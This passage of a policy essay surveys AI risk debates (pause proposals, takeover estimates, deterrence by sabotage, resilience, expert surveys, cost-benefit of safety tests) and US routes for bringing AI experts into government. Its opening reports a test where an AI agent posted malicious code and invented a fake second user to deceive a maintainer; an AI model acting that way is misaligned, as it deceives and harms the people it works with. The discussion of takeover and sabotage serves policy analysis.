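The next premise is that a very capable system may have different goals from people. Developers reward a model for answers that score well, which is different from teaching it to help. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) reports that Hinton told an audience in Toronto there are few examples in nature of "a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent systems". At the same event, Christiano described a British government test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a second user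 to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. The episode is good evidence that a current model will deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence that a later model would try to seize power, which would require much longer plans and give people many more chances to notice.

Christiano also thinks that no single method now available is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control, and that slowing down later will be harder than slowing down now. If a company held back a dangerous model, someone could steal it, or the techniques for building it, and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have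 fixed their security, which he expects to take months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share this view.

Mowshowitz's (2026) sympathetic account, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the pause as lasting until both security and alignment are ready. An official would need to know which description is right. Engineers can probably say when a building and its networks are secure, but there is no agreed test for when alignment is ready, so a pause that depends on alignment might have no end.

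These researchers' estimates need the same care. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he put the chance over the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be making the important decisions on Earth and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Hubinger estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years. The two 10% figures cover different events and periods, so neither confirms the other.

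Christiano's one-third is based on the assumption that nobody slows down, but his 10% is not. Dividing the 10% by the one-third therefore does not show that superintelligence, if it came, would take over about 30% of the time.

Reports of Hubinger's estimate differ on its conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that it applied "without proper safeguards", while CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), did not include that condition. The Chinese technology site TMTPost, in *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, gave his reasons. Hubinger considered today's models low-risk but worried about systems that improve themselves until they become superintelligent, and he said Anthropic had not found a way to align such a system.

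*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, an engineer's blog post (Gold, 2026), objects to putting numbers on existential risk from AI. It argues that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert measurement. The objection is right about the precision, because nobody can check whether such an estimate is well calibrated. But a company that releases a model, or a government that lets it, is already acting as though the risk were low enough. It is better to ask Christiano and Hubinger about the parts of their argument that somebody can test, such as whether an amateur can break into a laboratory.

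Another objection is that rivals would not pause. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. Christiano's partial answer is that if foreign spies can already take the companies' best ideas, American progress also helps China, so a pause gives up less of a lead than it seems to. If the companies' secrets are safer than he thinks, the pause could set the United States back six months or more.

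### Deterrence between rival states

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to both cheat on a voluntary pause and sabotage an all-out race. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country rushing towards superintelligence endangers every other country, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the system and harm them along with itself. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and they could do so fairly easily, by hacking in to corrupt a training run or, at worst, by attacking the data centre. Governments that understand this will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear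 age, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to agree on how a response would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The other two are keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and strengthening the American economy and armed forces, partly by making more chips in the United States.

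*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but raises several problems. Sabotage could lead to a wider military conflict. Deterrence would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If companies protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, a government could threaten them only with missiles, which would make every crisis more dangerous.

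The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government can want to stop a rival's project and still decide that an attack is too risky. If the rival expects that decision, the threat of attack will not deter it.

The complaint that deterrence only slows AI down is less serious, because people who fear a loss of control want the extra time. It is harder to define a forbidden project. From outside, a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list the choice of thresholds and the surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution.

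### Building resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think most of this debate pays too little attention to what happens after a company builds a powerful model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than what the models can do. *AI as normal technology*, an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that set out this worldview, holds that a technology has its main effects once people have turned it into useful products and spread them through the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

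Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, which people ignore when they expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon. Treating the trials only as an obstacle also ignores the chance to improve them. The researchers want to know whether regulators can make testing faster without making it less safe.

They also expect capable models to remain widely available. If so, governments cannot rely only on aligning the models or keeping them from dangerous people, and must also make society better able to withstand misuse and failure. For a power company, that might mean keeping spare transformers and having a way to run the grid by hand.

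AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The most important disagreement is about what happens inside the AI companies. They can use AI for AI research without the acceptance from regulators, doctors and patients that a hospital needs for a new tool. If that research produces superintelligence within a year, slow adoption in hospitals won't protect anyone. Criminals can also start using AI without institutional approval.

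Kapoor and colleagues tested this possibility by giving frontier agents open-ended AI research to do. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, untidy ones. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano are mostly easy to check, so his evidence is compatible with theirs. But a test of one generation of agents goes out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat it with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the case for relying on slow institutions will be much weaker, though the spare transformers would still be worth having.

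### Where the positions agree

Officials can act without first deciding who is right. Protecting frontier models from theft appeals to people who want the United States to stay ahead, because it stops China from copying American work. It appeals to Christiano because it lets a company slow down without handing the work to someone less careful, and to Hendrycks and colleagues because it keeps dangerous models from terrorists. Kapoor and colleagues would probably rely on it less, since they expect similar models to become available anyway.

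*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), treats resilience as a core part of competing with other countries. A country whose banks and hospitals can survive an AI failure can safely adopt AI faster, so even someone who cares only about that competition has a reason to fund resilience.

People with quite different forecasts can also agree on what to do. In November 2026 Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought the chance was high enough to need a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty on superintelligence.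 Someone who puts the American lead first may well reject that advice, since chip controls antagonise China.

Agreement on a measure can hide a later conflict. Better security against hackers suits three of the positions, but it also removes the mildest form of sabotage and leaves a worried rival with more violent ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to see some of what happens in data centres, while a security officer at an AI company would prefer them to see nothing. If a department adopts both policies, someone has to decide who may see which parts of a data centre's work.

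### Why AI experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Severin Field (2025) investigated such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people with experience in AI, mostly researchers who had published at a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, at most about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

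Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. At least a fifth of respondents must have thought that the risks are overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them. It is reasonable to hold both views, and politicians who divide experts into believers and sceptics will overlook the people who do.

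The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. In the whole sample, 35% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51% expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

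Respondents who knew less about AI safety research also worried less. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

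Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read the safety literature. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could equally argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with machine learning.

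An experiment in the survey supports the same conclusion. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, ranging from a calm argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects could have been due to chance. One short reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people continued past it. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation should probably have had some effect.

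A safety fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. The clusters are more useful because they can help an official decide what to ask when two specialists give opposite advice. Asking "Do you expect this system to have goals of its own?" and "What would stop us from turning it off?" will probably reveal more than asking for another percentage.

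### When a safety test is worth the delay

A calculation can sometimes narrow the disagreement. In this invented example, the government is deciding whether to require one more safety test before a company releases a model. The delay costs $2 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Without the test, the model has a probability p of causing $500 billion in harm, for example through a long power grid failure. The test cuts that probability by a fifth, perhaps because it finds 40% of the dangerous faults and the company fixes half of those.

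> Average saving from the test: p × 0.2 × $500 billion = p × $100 billion
>
> Break-even point: p × $100 billion = $2 billion, so p = 2%

If the harm has a 5% chance, the test lowers it to 4% and saves $5 billion on average, well above its $2 billion cost. If the chance is 1%, the test saves only $1 billion and the government should skip it. The official only needs to know whether the chance of harm is above 2%. Experts who disagree over whether it is 5% or 50% don't need to settle that for this decision.

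The break-even point moves a long way when the other figures change:

| Change to the example | Harm must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| No change | 2% |
| Test cuts the chance by half | 0.8% |
| Test cuts the chance by a twentieth | 8% |
| Delay costs $10 billion | 10% |
| Harm is worth $50 billion | 20% |
| Harm is worth $5 trillion | 0.2% |

Officials tend to ask how bad the harm would be, but the quality of the test matters just as much. A test that finds few faults, or finds faults that nobody can fix, is poor value for money even when the danger is large. Evidence on how often testers have caught real problems would narrow the range of estimates more than another survey about the risk of catastrophe.

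The $500 billion figure also depends on a judgement about what to count. If officials value preventing one death at $10 million, an assumed round figure, then $500 billion could represent 50,000 deaths and no property damage. A government implicitly puts a price on preventing deaths when it decides how much to spend on safety, even if it rejects any such conversion, as some people do.

### A rule for when nobody trusts the probabilities

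An official who believes none of the estimates of p can compare regrets instead. Regret here means the gap between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, once everyone knows what happened. Under a rule called minimax regret, the official picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The test has three possible outcomes, with costs in billions of dollars:

| What turns out to be true | Cost with test | Cost without test | Regret from testing | Regret from not testing |
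|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was harmless | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The test prevents the harm | 2 | 500 | 0 | 498 |
| The harm happens despite the test | 502 | 500 | 2 | 0 |

Testing can cause at most $2 billion of regret, while not testing could cause $498 billion. An official who follows this rule will therefore require the test even if the chance of harm is only 1%, although the earlier calculation came out against testing at that probability.

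The rule is seriously flawed because it ignores probabilities. The official would pay for the test even if the harm had a one in a billion chance. The result also depends on which possibilities somebody thought to list, so anyone who can add a frightening enough case can choose it. If someone added a case in which the model was harmless but the delay let a rival gain an advantage worth $600 billion, testing would cost $602 billion in that case and releasing the model at once would cost nothing. The largest regret from testing would then be $602 billion, and under the rule the official should skip the test.

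The rule is more useful as a check than as a way to decide. If average losses favour one option and the worst regret favours the other, the adviser should say which outcome causes the difference and ask what evidence supports it. An outcome that nobody can support with evidence should not settle the decision just because the losses would be large.

### What the sums leave out

A country can rebuild and write better rules after losing $500 billion, but nobody could do so after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Assigning these outcomes a larger dollar value does little to help. If officials value such a loss at $1,000 trillion, the test pays for itself at a chance of one in 100,000, and a still larger figure would justify almost any delay for almost any reason.

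Some people prefer a fixed limit for losses of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near Compton's limit for AI. A 10% risk would be about 33,000 times that limit. But nobody can calculate the risk from a superintelligence the way physicists calculated a bomb's effect on nitrogen, so an official who accepted the limit might never be able to show that any frontier model met it.

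Small risks also add up when companies take them repeatedly. A 2% chance of disaster may look tolerable for one model, but over 20 releases with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). A department that judges each release separately could approve all 20 without anyone having agreed to the combined risk.

Delay is usually easier to reverse than release. A company that waits can still release its model next month, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. This favours waiting when a few weeks will bring useful evidence. Some delays can't be reversed, though, since a patient may die before a new drug arrives, and a lead over a rival may be hard to regain.

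Even unlikely reactions from rivals can change the answer. If the delay adds half a percentage point to the chance that a rival gains an advantage worth $400 billion, the expected cost rises by $2 billion and the break-even chance rises from 2% to 4%. But the rival might also slow down once it no longer feared losing, which would lower the cost of the test. As Mitre told the Senate subcommittee, governments' beliefs about one another's AI may matter as much as what the AI can do.

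RAND has run exercises on such reactions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an AI crisis and discuss it with someone playing the national security adviser. These exercises can reveal a response that nobody had included in the analysis, but they can't show how likely it is, because the participants are not the Chinese government.

A test often protects people other than those who pay for it. In the example, the company loses much of the $2 billion, while the public would suffer most of the $500 billion. If the company expected to bear the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, its break-even point would be 20% instead of 2%. Between those two figures, a sensible company would skip a test that is worthwhile for the country. This is a reason for government to require the test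 even if the company is careful and honest.

Delaying a model can also hurt its potential users, such as a small firm that can't afford a lawyer or a hospital short of staff. These users are rarely represented in policy meetings. People in other countries have even less say, although a failure that spreads through shared software would reach them as quickly as it reached Americans.

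## Moving between research organisations and government

An official deciding whether a safety test is worth a delay would benefit from a colleague who knows how often such tests find real faults. People with this knowledge usually work at a university, a research group or an AI company. Officials can read their papers and invite them to meetings, or a department can bring them in to work for a year or two, so that they see drafts while there is still time to change them.

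Many senior American officials have also worked in research organisations. In the 2022 survey by Avey and colleagues, 29% had worked at a think tank or private foundation, 38% had held a post at a university and 62% had worked in the private sector. Officials could choose several answers, and on average they chose almost two. Nearly half of those who gave their length of service had worked in government for 25 years or more.

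The survey did not ask which job came first, so it does not distinguish a professor who became an assistant secretary from a general who retired to a think tank. The researchers found officials' contact details mainly through web searches, which makes a former official with a university staff page easier to find than one who has stopped working. The true shares may therefore be lower.

### The routes in

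The way a person enters government determines who pays them, how long they can stay and whether they can make decisions. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study from the Institute for Law & AI, examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI specialists during an emergency. The table's information on temporary routes comes from that study. The fellowship rows are based on the terms of Horizon, whose fellows work in both Congress and federal agencies.

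| Route | Who pays | Who is eligible | How long | Permitted work | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship in Congress | The fellowship programme | People whom the programme selects and an office accepts | One year, sometimes two | Whatever the office assigns | Those of the House or Senate |
| Fellowship in an agency | The fellowship programme | The same, though some posts need a security clearance | One year, sometimes two | Whatever the agency assigns, within the fellow's legal status | Those that go with the fellow's legal status |
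| IPA assignment | The agency, the home organisation or both | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days' employment | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Broad; can lead projects but not supervise federal staff | Generally the same as for federal employees |
| Expert or consultant | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody if the person waives pay | Anyone, including company staff | No limit if on call; otherwise a year at a time | Only work that regular staff don't do | The same as for federal employees |
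| Schedule A | The agency | Depends on the category; often anyone | From 60 days a year to four years | Fairly broad | The same as for federal employees |
| Special government employee | The agency, an outside employer or both | Temporary staff whom the agency expects to serve 130 days a year or fewer | 130 days in any 365 | Depends on the appointment | Somewhat looser |
| Political appointment | The government | People the administration chooses; the Senate confirms the most senior | Usually no longer than the president's term | Can supervise staff and settle policy | The same as for other federal employees |
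| Civil service | The government | Usually people who win a competition for the job | Open-ended or a fixed term | All the work of the office | The standard federal rules |

A fellowship provides money and introductions, but not the legal status needed to work in an agency. For that, a fellow still needs one of the other routes. Schedule A has a category for fellowship programmes that allows up to four years.

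IPA assignments are attractive mainly because they can cost the government nothing. The agency and the home organisation can split the cost however they like, so a university can lend the government a professor and keep paying the full salary. A foundation can cover the university's costs, an arrangement that has caused a political dispute over donor-funded staff. But either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the home organisation. After four continuous years, the person has to go back for at least twelve months.

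Experts and consultants can come from anywhere, and those who waive federal pay can keep their usual salary. They can't cover staff shortages or make final policy decisions. Agencies' inspectors sometimes check for violations, which may be one reason agencies make few of these appointments. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in 2021, up from two in the preceding years.

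Schedule A is a list of exceptions to competitive hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, can add to the list without asking Congress, so Schedule A is probably the easiest route to adapt for AI. One category covers any "critical hiring need", but only for 30 days with one 30-day extension. Another lets university faculty work for the government up to 130 days a year.

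An agency can give someone it hires temporarily the status of special government employee. This lets them accept a salary from an outside employer for their government work, which the law forbids for nearly all regular employees. But like every federal employee, they commit a criminal offence if they take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.

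Unlike borrowed experts, political appointees and senior civil servants have the authority to manage staff and sign off on decisions. OPM has tried to bring more technologists into ordinary federal jobs through Tech Force, a two-year programme. About 500 engineers had started, according to Robles (2026) in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. That was roughly half the initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), though Kupor, OPM's director, thought the programme was going "really well".

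### Borrowing an engineer from an AI company

To see how these rules combine, suppose the Commerce Department wants an engineer from a frontier AI company to spend four months helping its staff test a rival's new model.

The department can't use an IPA assignment, because the law excludes for-profit companies. The exclusion covers public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a stated social purpose but can still make profits. The institute thought OpenAI's non-profit arm might make some of its staff eligible, but considered this unclear.

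Company staff are eligible for expert appointments, but the department already employs people who test models, so its reviewers may object that the engineer would be doing those employees' work. A critical-need appointment under Schedule A avoids that objection but lasts only 60 days. Another Schedule A category, for technical experts who consult occasionally, could cover all four months if the engineer worked on call instead of full time.

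Four months is about 87 working days, well under the 130-day limit, so the engineer could become a special government employee and keep the company's salary. The engineer's shares could still create a conflict of interest, because a bad result for the rival might raise their value. Technology companies often pay staff partly in stock, and federal ethics officials see a possible conflict as soon as someone receives it, even if they can't sell it yet. Selling the shares wouldn't solve the problem, because the law also counts the interests of the engineer's employer, which would gain from the rival's failure too.

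The department could seek a waiver, but it is hard to imagine a strong case for one here. A more sensible option would be to keep the engineer away from this model and ask for help with test methods in general. Hiring the engineer's company as a contractor would avoid most of the rules on individual employees, but separate rules on companies' conflicts of interest would still apply, and contractors can't make decisions that belong to the government.

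A researcher from the non-profit METR could do the job much more easily, on an IPA assignment. The rules therefore favour research organisations over companies, which prevents some serious conflicts of interest but makes it harder for the department to bring in many of the people who build frontier models.

### Why hiring takes months

Even these quicker routes usually take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and an IPA assignment can take a year. The three-to-six-month figure is only an informed estimate. It comes from guidance on IPA hiring by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, which thought Schedule A hiring probably took about as long.

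An organisation's first IPA assignment is likely to be its slowest, because an agency has to certify that the organisation is eligible and lawyers on both sides have to agree terms. The certification is permanent and other agencies can generally rely on it, so a think tank that lends people regularly should find the process easier, which gives established organisations an advantage over new ones.

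Getting a security clearance often takes longer than getting hired. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, partly because investigators interview the applicant's family, neighbours and former colleagues. Someone who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it. An interim clearance can shorten the wait by several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

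These delays can use up most of a short appointment. A fellow who applies for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of a twelve-month appointment and receives it after nine months has only three months left for classified work. The agency could start the process before the fellow arrives, but it would have to choose the fellow and pay for the investigation earlier. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000.

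Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, and people from other countries received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use can also count against an applicant, and agencies differ in how many years back they look.

Low pay discourages some experts from joining government. Even the highest base salary for an expert paid by the federal government is well below what OpenAI offered for the evaluation job that Egan and colleagues cited. Hiring managers who don't know the field may also struggle to judge candidates, especially since some excellent AI researchers have no advanced degree.

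An emergency would make some of these problems worse, because the specialist's employer would need them at the same time. One expert told the institute that academics can struggle to get leave for an IPA assignment even in ordinary times, with plenty of notice.

The institute's main proposal is a reserve corps of specialists who would get their clearances in advance, keep their normal jobs and train together until the government called them up. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered something similar, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "top non-governmental experts", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its commentary *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, interpreted this as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire the AI talent it would need in a crisis.

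The memorandum did not explain how the reserve would work. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* that the terms on which the government would use companies' employees and knowledge were unclear. A reserve could shorten the wait considerably, but conflicts of interest would remain. A reservist called up because a company's model had failed might own shares in that company or its main competitor.

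### What fellowships offer

Remco Zwetsloot started Horizon after helping recruit staff for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He found it risky to hire technical people who had never worked in policy, and often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he described Horizon's work as mainly cultural, because AI engineers and government hiring managers come from very different worlds and may never meet.

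Fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training, including practice in writing memos. They then talk to possible hosts in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Once they start, Horizon pays them and the host supervises their work. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, can only go to think tanks.

Horizon has raised its pay, and in 2026 it added a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who could start quickly in executive branch offices. The figures exclude benefits:

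| Programme | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | – |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2026 cohort | $75,000 | $113,000 | – |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | – | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | from $250,000 |

*2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement, lists the 2026 cohort's pay. The newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship is open only to US citizens, with preference for people who have held a security clearance (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). The regular fellowship is open to anyone eligible to work in the United States, according to a listing at Rutgers.

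In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying fellows so much that a fellowship attracted people who would not later work for a government salary. By that reasoning, someone who earns $200,000 on the rapid programme may be less likely to stay in government than a regular fellow on $130,000. But the rapid programme is for people who can help immediately, and if they spend a useful year in an understaffed office, it may not matter much whether they stay.

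These programmes are small. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to add 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, had 15 fellows in its 2026 cohort, its sixteenth.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight fellows with Democratic offices, six with Republican offices and one with the House Appropriations Committee. One fellow works on export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A fellow in such a job could help a member tell a good technical argument from a company's talking points, though the list doesn't show whether any fellow has done so.

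Work in an agency can depend more directly on who is president. TechCongress created an *AI Security Fellowship* to help agencies carry out President Biden's order on AI, which Trump later rescinded. Fellows who understood AI could still be useful, but the order their work was based on no longer applied.

### Do the fellows stay?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in its call for the 2027 cohort that over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* repeats this figure. In 2025 Horizon also gave a figure of 100%, which included people who had gone on to graduate programmes. Both figures can be accurate, but the first is more useful for judging how many fellows stayed in policy work.

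Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but it thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Fellows who owe their job to a programme are likely to speak well of it, and Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors.

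None of these figures shows what would have happened without the fellowship. If 90 of 100 alumni work in policy, but 70 of them would have found a policy job anyway, the programme added only 20 people. The 70 is invented, but the real number could well be high because Horizon selects for people who want careers in public service.

Horizon could better estimate the fellowship's effect by following finalists it narrowly rejected. If 60% of them were working in policy five years later, compared with 90% of fellows, the fellowship would have added at most about 30 percentage points, and probably less if the fellows were already stronger candidates. Choosing between equally good finalists by lottery would give even better evidence, but with cohorts of 35 it would take several years to detect anything but a large effect.

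Horizon can also point to particular jobs its fellows did. In 2023, Zwetsloot cited a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. That is a real contribution, but it has little to do with AI, and the account comes from the head of the organisation that placed the fellow.

### Four careers

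The people who move at the top are easier to follow, though four well-known cases can't show how often each pattern occurs.

Jason Matheny funded research at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' funding arm, then produced it at CSET, used it in the White House and returned to producing it at RAND. Ben Buchanan and Jeff Alstott made some of the same moves.

Buchanan could take an IPA assignment because CSET belongs to a university, which makes its staff eligible. The assignment gave him no formal authority over federal employees, so his influence on the 2022 chip controls must have come largely from the trust of people who had it, such as Jake Sullivan. In the White House he could help turn his ideas about computing power into policy without waiting for an official to read his work.

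James Baker led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 to 2025. The office studied how technology and social change would affect the armed forces over decades. In 2016 it concluded that robotics and AI would make warfare cheaper and faster and reduce the advantage of very expensive aircraft. Baker left after the Pentagon closed the office in March 2025 as part of cuts to basic research. The Pentagon opened a smaller version that October.

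Baker joined Anthropic in May 2026 to lead work on how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*. He told the outlet that the greatest risk was to the long-term survival of present institutions, and that he had joined Anthropic partly to study that risk. By then, President Trump had ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products over six months. Anthropic therefore probably did not hire Baker mainly to win contracts, though his knowledge of how the Pentagon worked could also help the company in its dispute with the department.

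Dan Driscoll's move was more obviously connected to sales. He stepped down as secretary of the Army in September 2026 after 18 months, and two months later became OpenAI's senior counsellor for national security modernisation. OpenAI said he would advise outside partners and help its own teams understand what national security institutions need.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw the appointment as part of a trend. OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and Lee thought the company was hiring significant officials to strengthen its business with government agencies. Lee also thought the former Army Secretary's appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

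One reason for concern is that Driscoll had pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of ordering custom software, a policy that could benefit OpenAI. There is no public evidence that he did so with a job in mind, and many people with no ties to OpenAI favour the same policy. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, if they worked on it personally and substantially. But they can explain to a new employer how a department makes decisions, which may be more useful than a meeting about one contract.

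### What movement gains and costs

Much of what an adviser learns in government never appears in a report. After a year in a department, a researcher knows which office can quietly block a proposal, and that a plan that needs new money is too late for this year's budget if it arrives in March. A former official at a think tank can use that knowledge to propose something the department could do. A technical specialist who moves into government can tell colleagues that a company's impressive test result came from an easy test, before they cite it in a memo.

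People who have worked together trust one another's judgement. An official with an hour to decide will call someone whose past advice was good, and that person may be able to say "I don't know" without losing the official's confidence. But access through old colleagues is unfair to equally good researchers who have never worked in Washington. It can also make a group less likely to question its assumptions.

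Some of CSET's people helped to make policy on chip controls, a subject the centre had studied. They may well have been right, but if former colleagues write the research, design the policy and later assess the results, an error in the original idea could survive all three stages. A department can reduce this risk by asking someone outside this group to make the best case that the policy has failed.

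Officials who expect to work for an AI company may also become more careful about criticising it. This is hard to detect, because a memo softened to please a future employer can look the same as one from an official who thinks the danger is small. The law bars officials who are negotiating for a job with a company from working on matters that affect its finances, but it doesn't cover officials who only hope for an offer next year.

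Moving between employers doesn't always make people cautious. Zwetsloot argued that some former employees of big AI companies are quite critical because of what they saw there. While on the OpenAI Foundation's board, Paul Christiano called for a pause that would cover OpenAI. However, he has a strong reputation and presumably many job offers, so he can probably be blunter than a junior official who needs the next job.

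When people move, the organisation they leave has to replace them. CSET lost its founder and the head of a project to the White House, which helped its ideas reach officials but made its research harder. Government also loses experience through its own decisions, such as closing Baker's office and removing the director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. When a one-year fellow leaves, the office may have to explain the same technical points to a successor, or wait months for one to arrive. Zwetsloot, whose organisation depends on fellowships, said they were "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs permanent expertise of its own.

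## Building expertise inside government: the American and British AI testing institutes

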